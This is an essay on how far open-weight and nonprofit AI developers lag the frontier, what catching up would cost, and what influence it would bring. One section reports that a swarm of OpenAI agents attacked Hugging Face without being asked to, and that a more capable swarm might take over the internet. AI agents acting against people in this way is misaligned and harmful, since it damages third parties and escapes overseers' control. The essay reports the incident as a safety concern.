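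All these comparisons omit the leaders' unreleased models. If a company has been using a stronger model internally for three months, a follower four months behind its public model is really seven months behind. Distillation may truly improve a follower's model, but a lag shortened this way depends on continued access to the leader's outputs and does not show how quickly the follower could advance alone.

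Even a correct benchmark score can be a poor guide to usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over it in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

### Whose lag is it?

These figures describe the best open-weight model at the time, so every other open-weight developer is further behind. Money helps, but it doesn't guarantee second place. Amazon is one of the richest companies in the world, and its Ergo was almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's count.

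The leading developers in this group are mostly companies with investors or a large parent company. Reflection AI, an American start-up that plans to release open-weight models, raised more than $2 billion before releasing its first model, according to Mint. That is twice the middle budget considered here.

None of these measurements gives a lag for fully open models from nonprofits. The closest evidence is about Olmo 3, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. That is impressively efficient, but the strongest open-weight models are much larger. A nonprofit that publishes everything should expect a lag well above four months unless it can match Moonshot's or Zhipu's resources.

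### What a few months are worth

The importance of a lag depends on how fast the leaders are improving. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. If this length doubles every *T* months, then

leader's time horizon / follower's time horizon = 2^(lag / *T*)

If the doubling time is four months, a follower four months behind can therefore handle tasks half as long as the leader can. Mozilla found a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, a leader 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the follower can. The table shows what followers could do if the leader's horizon were 12 hours, roughly Mozilla's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

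| Lag | Follower's horizon if the leader's doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 8 months | 3 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 12 months | 1.5 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 24 months | 11 minutes | 35 minutes |

The difference in the top row hardly matters for many users. Mozilla estimates that both kinds of model can do tasks of under eight hours and neither can do tasks of more than twelve, so the difference affects only tasks in between. A nonprofit two years behind, as in the bottom row, would have a different kind of tool. It could still study how such models work, but it would learn little firsthand about what AI can do over a full working day.

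Mozilla also found that the horizons of open-weight models were doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Such extrapolations may be unreliable. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index until it reached zero, which gave the date in the title. When he repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

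The lag narrowed most clearly between GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses results from the WeirdML benchmark, open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Since then the lag seems to have stayed between three and ten months, depending on the test.

### The lag of a poorer follower

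A simple model shows how lag depends on money. Suppose the leader's computation grows by a factor *g* each year and the efficiency of the best algorithms grows by a factor *e* (not the base of natural logarithms). The follower has a fraction *f* of the leader's computation and learns about each new algorithm *d* years late.

If the leader's effective compute is *C* at the start, after *t* years it is *C* × *g*^*t* × *e*^*t*. The follower's is *f* × *C* × *g*^*t* × *e*^(*t* − *d*). The lag is the number of years we must go back to find the leader at the follower's present level, so

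(*g* × *e*)^(−lag) = *f* × *e*^(−*d*)

Taking logarithms gives

lag = [ln(1/*f*) + *d* ln *e*] / [ln *g* + ln *e*]

With *g* = 5, *e* = 3 and *d* = 0.5, a follower with 10 per cent of the leader's computation is about 1.05 years behind, and one with 1 per cent is about 1.9 years behind. Cutting the follower's computation by nine-tenths therefore adds only about ten months to its lag, because the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold every year.

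These inputs are illustrative. Published estimates of *e* vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which is about 2.5 a year. The Dwarkesh Podcast's small experiments on data and training recipes suggest about 1.9. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall in the compute needed for a fixed low score, which comes to roughly 5.

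| Algorithmic gain per year, *e* | Lag with 10% of the leader's computation | Lag with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.17 years | 2.19 years |
| 2.5 | 1.09 years | 2.00 years |
| 3 | 1.05 years | 1.90 years |
| 5 | 0.97 years | 1.68 years |

The lag changes surprisingly little. It is a weighted average of the delay the follower would have if only computation mattered (1.43 years in the 10 per cent case) and the half-year delay in learning algorithms. A larger *e* gives more weight to the shorter delay.

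The choice of *g* matters more. Epoch AI's compute estimates, some of which it labels speculative, imply that OpenAI used only about three times as much computation for GPT-5 in 2025 as for GPT-4 in 2023. At that growth rate, about 1.6-fold a year, the follower with 10 per cent would be 1.8 years behind. The jump from GPT-4 to xAI's much larger Grok 4 implies growth of almost fourfold a year. When the leader's compute grows more slowly, the same advantage puts it further ahead in time because it took longer to build.

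So far the follower's computation has grown as fast as the leader's. If the follower's grows only 1.4-fold a year while the leader's grows fivefold, the lag widens by about 0.47 years every year (ln(5/1.4) / ln 15).

The formula also assumes that the time a follower takes to learn new algorithms stays the same. AI that helps with research could lengthen that delay, because the leaders can run more copies of better models. Transformer reported in July that OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" on about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. If such systems speed up research substantially, a follower could lose ground even if it holds its share of the chips.

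### Why real followers do better than the formula

The best open-weight developers have been much less than a year behind, despite having far less computation. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a ninth to a twelfth of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. Moonshot released the model less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

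Distillation could explain much of this. We can treat it as multiplying the follower's effective compute. With the inputs used above, a follower with 10 per cent of the leader's compute needs a sevenfold boost to cut its lag to four months, and a boost of just under threefold to cut it to the eight months CAISI measured. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation gives a severalfold boost, but less than tenfold. A boost of that size could account for the eight-month lag and perhaps the four-month one, though this does not prove that distillation is the actual explanation.

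Faster copying of algorithms would help less. A follower with a tenth of the computation would be ten months behind even if it learned every algorithm immediately. It would also have to wait for its own training run to finish, which Epoch suggests typically takes three months. Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro would leave hardly any time to copy a new model after its release, so Moonshot must have been doing much of the work in parallel.

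Some leaders also use computation inefficiently. Epoch's speculative estimate of the computation used for Grok 4 is about 86 times its figure for Kimi K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower on the index. A follower can avoid repeating another developer's large, inefficient run. Measurement flaws also account for some of the difference, since benchmark tuning and unreleased models both make followers look closer than they are.

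Epoch AI doubts that a developer can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computation. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models, and can test new methods at larger scale. Epoch AI does not rule out a surprise from a major algorithmic breakthrough.

A nonprofit might not get the same boost. Anthropic and the American government accuse several of the fastest followers of distilling the closed leaders' models without permission, which a nonprofit generally could not do. If those accusations are right, a nonprofit that trained its own model lawfully might have a lag closer to the formula's estimate than to Moonshot's lag.

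### Three budgets against the leaders

At Sacra's estimated third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $39 billion a year on compute. The table puts each nonprofit budget into the formula as a share of that spending. It assumes that the nonprofit spends its whole budget on compute, which is too generous, and that it pays the same price as Anthropic. The last column counts only half of Anthropic's spending, on the guess that the other half goes to serving customers rather than building the next model.

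| Yearly budget | Share of Anthropic's bill | Lag by the formula | Lag if half the bill serves customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.25% | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |
| $1 billion | 2.5% | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| $10 billion | 25% | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |

Only the largest budget keeps a nonprofit just months behind. The middle budget might also keep it that close if distillation helps, since a fourfold boost from distillation would cut the lag by about six months. The smallest budget leaves a nonprofit around two years behind if it trains its own model, although it could download someone else's model and build on that.

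A comparison with other followers is more encouraging. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic spent $7.3 billion, those two companies together spent less than $730 million, so a nonprofit with $1 billion could have outspent them that year. Zhipu went on to make the strongest open-weight model for hacking. However, both companies had experienced teams and paid Chinese salaries, and their budgets may have grown since.

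The leaders can also keep increasing their spending, because customers pay for part of it. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. At that rate, it takes in as much as the largest nonprofit budget in less than two months. A nonprofit with few customers would have to find new donors to fund every increase. This difficulty led OpenAI to create its capped-profit company.

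Money is not always enough to get chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000, but Huawei could offer only 8 per cent of that. Transformer put Huawei's expected output for the year at 750,000, to be split among all Chinese AI companies, so Liang wanted more than a quarter of it. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. He was talking to investors and had some reason to blame the chips for DeepSeek's position, but his request gives an idea of the scale he considered necessary.

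An American nonprofit would not face export controls and could buy Nvidia's chips or rent them from a cloud company, but it would compete for them with customers that place orders worth tens of billions of dollars. Epoch expects the leading American companies to have data centres that each contain millions of chips.

### What cheap models really cost

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that built a frontier-class model on a small budget. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This figure covers only the final run, and DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the upfront cost of the cluster, which DeepSeek owned.

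The roughly $6 million that DeepSeek reported leaves out experiments, which are a large part of the real cost. MiniMax and Zhipu both use much more computation on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI, even though they can copy many ideas from the leaders. A nonprofit that budgeted only $6 million would run out of money before it knew which model to train.

Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up with about 30 staff, is a more useful comparison. In late 2025 it trained an open-weight model called Trinity Large in a 33-day run on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Mint put the budget for the effort at roughly $20 million, out of the $50 million the company had raised. The run used about 1.6 million chip-hours, which would have cost just over $3 million at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed in its own estimate. B300 chips are newer and cost more to rent, but the gap between $3 million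 and $20 million still shows how much a reported cost depends on what it includes.

A nonprofit with $100 million a year could afford five efforts of Arcee's size. Arcee's Trinity Large is much smaller than the top models and trails those from Anthropic and OpenAI on many leading benchmarks. Arcee showed that a small team can train a large model competently on a modest budget, but not that such a team can stay near the frontier. Its plans for larger models depend on raising more money.

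Staff would be another major expense. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, against roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Two hundred researchers at $350,000 each would cost $70 million, leaving a nonprofit with a $100 million budget little to spend on chips. The same team would take 7 per cent of a $1 billion budget.

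That calculation uses junior salaries, and the best-known researchers get far more. A nonprofit could pay less if people cared enough about its mission, hire in cheaper countries, or keep its team small, as Arcee did. For the two larger budgets, computation will probably be a bigger problem than ordinary salaries, though a few senior people who have led very large training runs might be hard to hire at any salary a charity's board would accept.

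### A falling price and a rising one

The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. Mozilla found that the price of running the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer's graphics card have matched frontier performance within a year. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

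These are prices for using a model, and they don't always fall. DeepSeek at least doubled its output prices in August 2026. Training also gets cheaper, for similar reasons. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run that costs $90 million today would cost $30 million next year and $10 million the year after, even if chip prices did not fall.

Staying near the frontier becomes more expensive because the frontier moves. A follower needed $730 million to spend a tenth as much as Anthropic on compute in 2025, and $3.9 billion a year at the rate for the third quarter of 2026.

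A nonprofit with a fixed budget would build much better models over time but still fall further behind the leader. Suppose it spends $1 billion every year, chips give it 40 per cent more computation per dollar each year, and algorithms improve threefold a year. Its effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year. Under the formula, it would be 1.6 years behind today, and the lag would grow by nearly half a year every year. It would reach today's frontier in about 2.9 years, when the leader would be 2.9 years ahead.

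To keep its lag at 1.6 years, the nonprofit would have to increase its budget about 3.6-fold every year, from $1 billion to $3.6 billion, then almost $13 billion, then more than $45 billion. Staying near the frontier requires a budget that grows with the leaders' spending, which few foundations could sustain for more than a year or two. A donor who only wants a public model at today's level can wait for the price to fall.

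## What a place near the frontier would allow

A nonprofit needs a good reason to spend so much on keeping up. In 2018, before it created its capped-profit company, OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affected society, and that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough.

A developer close to the frontier might gain influence in six ways. The table shows roughly how far behind it could fall before each one stopped working. These limits are judgements, since nobody has measured them.

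| Route to influence | When it probably stops working |
|---|---|
| Safety research that needs highly capable models | 6 to 12 months behind for urgent problems, much later for basic research |
| Safety practices that rivals copy | About a year behind, when rivals no longer compete with the follower for staff and customers |
| Credibility with governments | A few months behind for new evidence of danger, with no clear limit for general advice |
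| Attracting staff who would otherwise join a rival | About a year behind, for people who want to work on the strongest models |
| Taking over if a leader stops | As soon as some other developer is closer |
| Joining forces with a leader | No fixed lag, because it depends on what the follower can offer |

### Safety research on capable models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expects that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

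OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise says the company's best safety work has come from its most capable models. This is weak evidence, because a company whose researchers mostly work with its newest models would find the same thing even if older ones would have been good enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that slowing down in 2023 to study the alignment of that year's models (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are a "gold mine". If he is right, researchers need a capable enough model, but it doesn't have to be the best. The open-weight models of late 2026 are far stronger than anything Anthropic had when it wrote its 2023 essay.

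Lag matters more when there is a deadline. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. If a problem becomes dangerous *M* months after it first appears in the leader's models, a follower *L* months behind has only *M* − *L* months to study it in its own models. If *M* is 6 to 12, as in Amodei's estimate, a follower four months behind has two to eight months, one eight months behind has at most four, and one a year behind has none. Amodei's range is a guess, and late research could still make later models safer.

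Training its own model may be a poor way for a nonprofit to do this research. By the earlier estimate, spending $1 billion a year would leave it about 1.6 years behind the frontier, but it could download an open-weight model that is only three to eight months behind. It would need its own model mainly to study the training process, for example by repeating a run with one change to find out what caused an unwanted behavior.

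A lot of safety research doesn't need a frontier model. In 2023 Anthropic planned to train small models to behave deceptively, because small models are too weak to do much harm. Its interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing, had also made progress on small language models. The results may not carry over to larger models, so some work on large ones is still necessary. But a nonprofit with $1 billion a year could employ 2,000 researchers at $350,000 each and have $300 million left for compute. If it tried to keep up with the leaders instead, it would spend most of the money on chips.

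### Practices that rivals copy

Anthropic hopes to improve the whole industry by example, which its chief executive calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. Rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk can help society oversee all the developers. Good practices also attract recruits. When candidates accept a job because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them.

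This is a chief executive's account of his own company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters to recruits. Customers could apply similar pressure, though Forethought notes that they would have to want safer systems and be able to identify them.

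In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak objected that the company had not explained why other laboratories would take any notice of its safety work. Competition for recruits gives them some reason to, but it may not help a nonprofit, because a company that can outbid the nonprofit for nearly every candidate has little reason to copy it. Rivals can also dismiss a cautious practice as workable only for a developer that is far behind. Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence but that a follower has some.

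### Recruiting from rivals

Hiring can be an alternative to racing. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, points out that many of the scientists who could build an atomic bomb preferred the United States to Germany. He wonders whether America could have hired them all and not built the bomb.

A nonprofit could slow a careless company by hiring away its leading researchers, if the company could not easily replace them. But to stay near the frontier, the nonprofit would need many of them to keep making models more capable. Moving them to safety research would be a clearer gain, although some would turn down a job that kept them away from the strongest models.

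Staff can also leave. A nonprofit that taught two hundred people to train very large models would add to the number of people its rivals could hire.

### Credibility with governments

A developer can show officials what its model does, which may be more convincing than a prediction. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, Amodei pointed to the effect of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on cybersecurity when he argued for mandatory testing of powerful models by outside experts. He also wanted a government agency to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic had previously backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois.

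Ojha notes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, as Anthropic caught up, and after Anthropic took the lead. A leading company might want regulation to hold back competitors, but Amodei's consistency makes pure self-interest less likely. We can't tell from this how much Anthropic's position helped, because legislators had their own reasons to worry about AI.

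A nonprofit could give governments a second opinion. If it were a few months behind the leading companies, it could check a company's claim that a danger was real, or that a proposed rule was impossible to follow, and it would have no product to protect. If it were a year behind, it would mostly be telling officials about models they already knew. Governments also have their own testers, such as AISI and CAISI, so the nonprofit's opinion might not add much.

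A close rival can also make it pointless to refuse a government's request. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military. Desmarais (2026) recounts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Some users boycotted ChatGPT in protest, but the military still got a frontier model. A nonprofit's refusal would have just as little effect on what a government could get, so long as a company was willing to sell the government something similar.

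### Taking over from a leader that stops

A leader that thought its models had become too dangerous might be more willing to stop if a careful follower were next in line. A nonprofit is unlikely to be next. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google stopped, the other two would still be in the race, with Moonshot not far behind, so even a nonprofit with a short lag could be fifth.

Saunders warns that even a close competitor may be unable to overtake the leader if it got close largely by copying. Gan's equation for copying and original research, with the rates worked out earlier, gives a rough estimate of the delay. A follower three months behind would need about eight months to catch a leader that had stopped, one six months behind would need twelve, and one a year behind about sixteen. The last figure is probably too low, because a follower that far behind would usually have less capacity for its own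 research.

The nonprofit would also need a safer method than the leader's to justify carrying on after the leader had stopped for a good reason. Otherwise its best contribution would be to stop as well and use its position to persuade others to do the same.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

A nonprofit could also join a leader without being close to the frontier, if it had something to offer. With $10 billion a year it might be able to bargain for safety tests or a say in major decisions, but $100 million would matter little to a company of Anthropic's size. The leader would also benefit from having one less competitor, and would benefit more if the nonprofit were close behind.

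The best-known promise of this kind is in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without enough time for safety. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

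OpenAI has never announced that it has used this clause. The wording lets OpenAI decide whether a rival shares its values, is careful enough and is ahead. The trigger also works poorly in a close race. If one project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, a project three months behind it probably does too, and each could expect the other to give way. Saunders thought the clause seemed mostly unrealistic.

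OpenAI appears to have moved away from the promise without formally withdrawing it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause as one way OpenAI had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles*, published in April by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out five principles and did not mention stepping aside. Altman wrote only that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. In June the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, but a policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published that month named the five new principles as the guide to its work.

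A nonprofit would do better to negotiate specific terms while it still has something the leader wants than to count on the leader keeping a promise like this. Even then, competition law could be an obstacle. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Anthropic as the closest test

Anthropic is the closest real example of a catch-up strategy because it has a public mission and began as a follower. Unlike a charity, it could raise money from investors.

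In its 2023 essay, Anthropic recognised that research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, which it wanted to avoid. But researchers who were too cautious would only ever work with systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic therefore generally didn't publish research that made models more capable. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic didn't promise in the essay to stay behind the frontier forever.

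Holding Claude back cannot have delayed the race by much. OpenAI released a similar product, ChatGPT, in November 2022, little more than half a year after Anthropic had trained Claude. Anthropic may have given up a big commercial advantage by waiting.

Anthropic has since become one of the leaders. Amodei admits a tension: a leading company has more power to raise others' standards, but it also speeds up the field. He believes the company's record justifies the strategy overall, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. He also thinks that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to superintelligence itself, and that its safety standards would still be badly inadequate if everyone met them.

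Matuschak saw a gap in the strategy at the start, because the 2023 essay didn't discuss the strong incentives Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have to go faster. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but its staff would still want to work on successful models, and its donors would want results. Anthropic defends its work on capabilities by saying that it produces the models its safety researchers study, and that a careful organisation must also know how to put new safety methods into real systems quickly. The need to apply safety methods quickly is a good reason to build models, but a much weaker reason to build the best ones.

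### How safety policies spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls the first of its kind. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and to withhold any model that was too risky until sufficient protections were in place. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models.

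Other leading companies then published similar policies. This is probably the best evidence that a follower can influence the leaders, because OpenAI's GPT-4 was still ahead of Claude at the time. The policy was also easy to copy, since a company could write its own version without buying more chips.

Anthropic's example was one of several pressures on these companies. Governments also wanted such policies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them. OpenAI's own staff influenced its policy, the Preparedness Framework. Saunders recalls that the first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at the "Critical" level of risk. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models at the top two levels unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI agreed. Anthropic's example may have made their case easier,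 but Saunders doesn't mention it.

The policies might well have appeared without Anthropic, though perhaps later and in a different form. Their effect on safety is harder to judge because they were voluntary and companies could change them. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete reported that Anthropic had not fully kept the promise. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated, and the company later pointed out that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But that policy didn't include the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had promised.

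A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop development for lack of adequate safeguards if it had no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had good reason to doubt that such a pause would achieve much, since rivals could carry on, but the change weakens the argument for being near the frontier. A company loses more by pausing when it has a close competitor, so the pledge was hardest to keep in the kind of race Anthropic had entered. If other companies copied Anthropic's promises, they might also copy this retreat.

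### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

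On 12 September, Altman pledged to match this. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right" but didn't commit to a policy.

OpenAI had several other reasons to make the pledge. The Hugging Face attack had put it under heavy pressure, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had already spent a total of six days on site to investigate. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman says slowing the frontier had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. So OpenAI might have invited evaluators in anyway. But Altman promised the same kind of access immediately after Amodei did, which is hard to explain without Amodei's example.

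Carrying out the promise took longer. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) notes that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations and announced its arrangement with METR in October.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's terms, which are among the most detailed, show the gap.

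| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Much as with a colleague, outside the restricted subjects | Approved employees, with OpenAI's involvement before any substantive conversation with others |
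| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, but it can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of OpenAI's evaluators could read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Evaluators can also ask to speak to more employees.

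Anthropic's programme has limits too. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things that Anthropic says evaluators need: expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish. So far only METR has the highest of the programme's three levels of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

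By November OpenAI also had new reasons to act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company over its safety record. OpenAI linked the evaluations to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. Amodei's example probably influenced Altman's promise in September, but its influence on what OpenAI delivered is less obvious.

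Anthropic was already at or near the frontier by then, so this case is weaker evidence than the 2023 policies of what a follower can achieve. It also suggests a much cheaper way to study frontier systems. METR is a nonprofit with no frontier model of its own, yet its staff can study the leader's systems from the inside with no lag. But the companies choose their evaluators and set the terms, whereas a nonprofit with its own model would not need permission to study it.

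### Whether a careful project needs a lead

All of these routes assume that a developer can do some good from behind. But a developer that aims to build advanced AI safely may need to be ahead. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, first drafted in 2017, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that a careful project needs a lead of a year or more, because safety work takes time and a project that stops to do it will lose to a careless one unless it is well ahead.

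In the discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay, Rob Bensinger quoted a 2017 strategy from their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the strategy, besides a lead, an adequate project would need trustworthy leadership, strong secrecy, a commitment to the common good, enough resources, a heavy emphasis on alignment, and developers who understood how their system solved problems. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions.

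No developer now has a one-year lead. If Yudkowsky is right, a follower that became the fourth or fifth strong competitor could not build advanced AI safely, and neither could anyone else.

A shorter lead might be enough if the nearest followers mostly copy the leader. The AI Futures Project judges that a six-month lead could then give the leader a year for safety work. This doesn't apply if rivals can do their own frontier research. A nonprofit with enough money to become such a rival would give a careful leader less time to stop and check, however good the nonprofit's intentions.

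## How one more competitor changes speed and safety in theory

A leader can use its lead to work on safety. If its nearest follower is six months behind, the leader can stop for almost six months to test its models and still reach advanced AI first. If a newcomer settles two months behind, the leader has only two months, even if nobody else has gained on it. A leader gets more time if its followers mostly copy, but with the rates from Gan's follower equation, that time would still fall from twelve months to at most six.

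The size of the leader's lead depends only on its nearest follower. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close together that a nonprofit 1.6 years behind would not shorten it. The nonprofit could still matter if progress came in jumps. If each follower had an independent 10 per cent chance of leaping past the leader during a pause, the leader would have a 19 per cent chance of being overtaken with two followers and a 27 per cent chance with three. If the three companies agreed to pause together, they could safely do so only until the nearest developer outside the agreement caught up. A newcomer would shorten that pause only if it was closer than Moonshot and refused to sign.

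This arithmetic treats each developer's speed as fixed, but developers react to one another. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. One more competitor makes the equilibrium more dangerous in some of their models of the AI race but not in others, mainly because the models use different assumptions about who causes a catastrophe and what the players have to lose.

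### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out the model that much later work refers to. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

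A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 1 a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities and the best one leads by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It would then get just under *s* − Δ, whereas letting the leader win would give it (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting pays when

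*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ / *e*

so a leader that wants to win can't set its safety above Δ / *e*. With a lead of 0.2, its limit is 0.2 at full enmity and 0.4 at half.

Adding teams usually narrows the gap between the best two. With *n* teams the average gap is μ / (*n* + 1), so with each new team the leader can take fewer safety precautions without losing its lead. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1.

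| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

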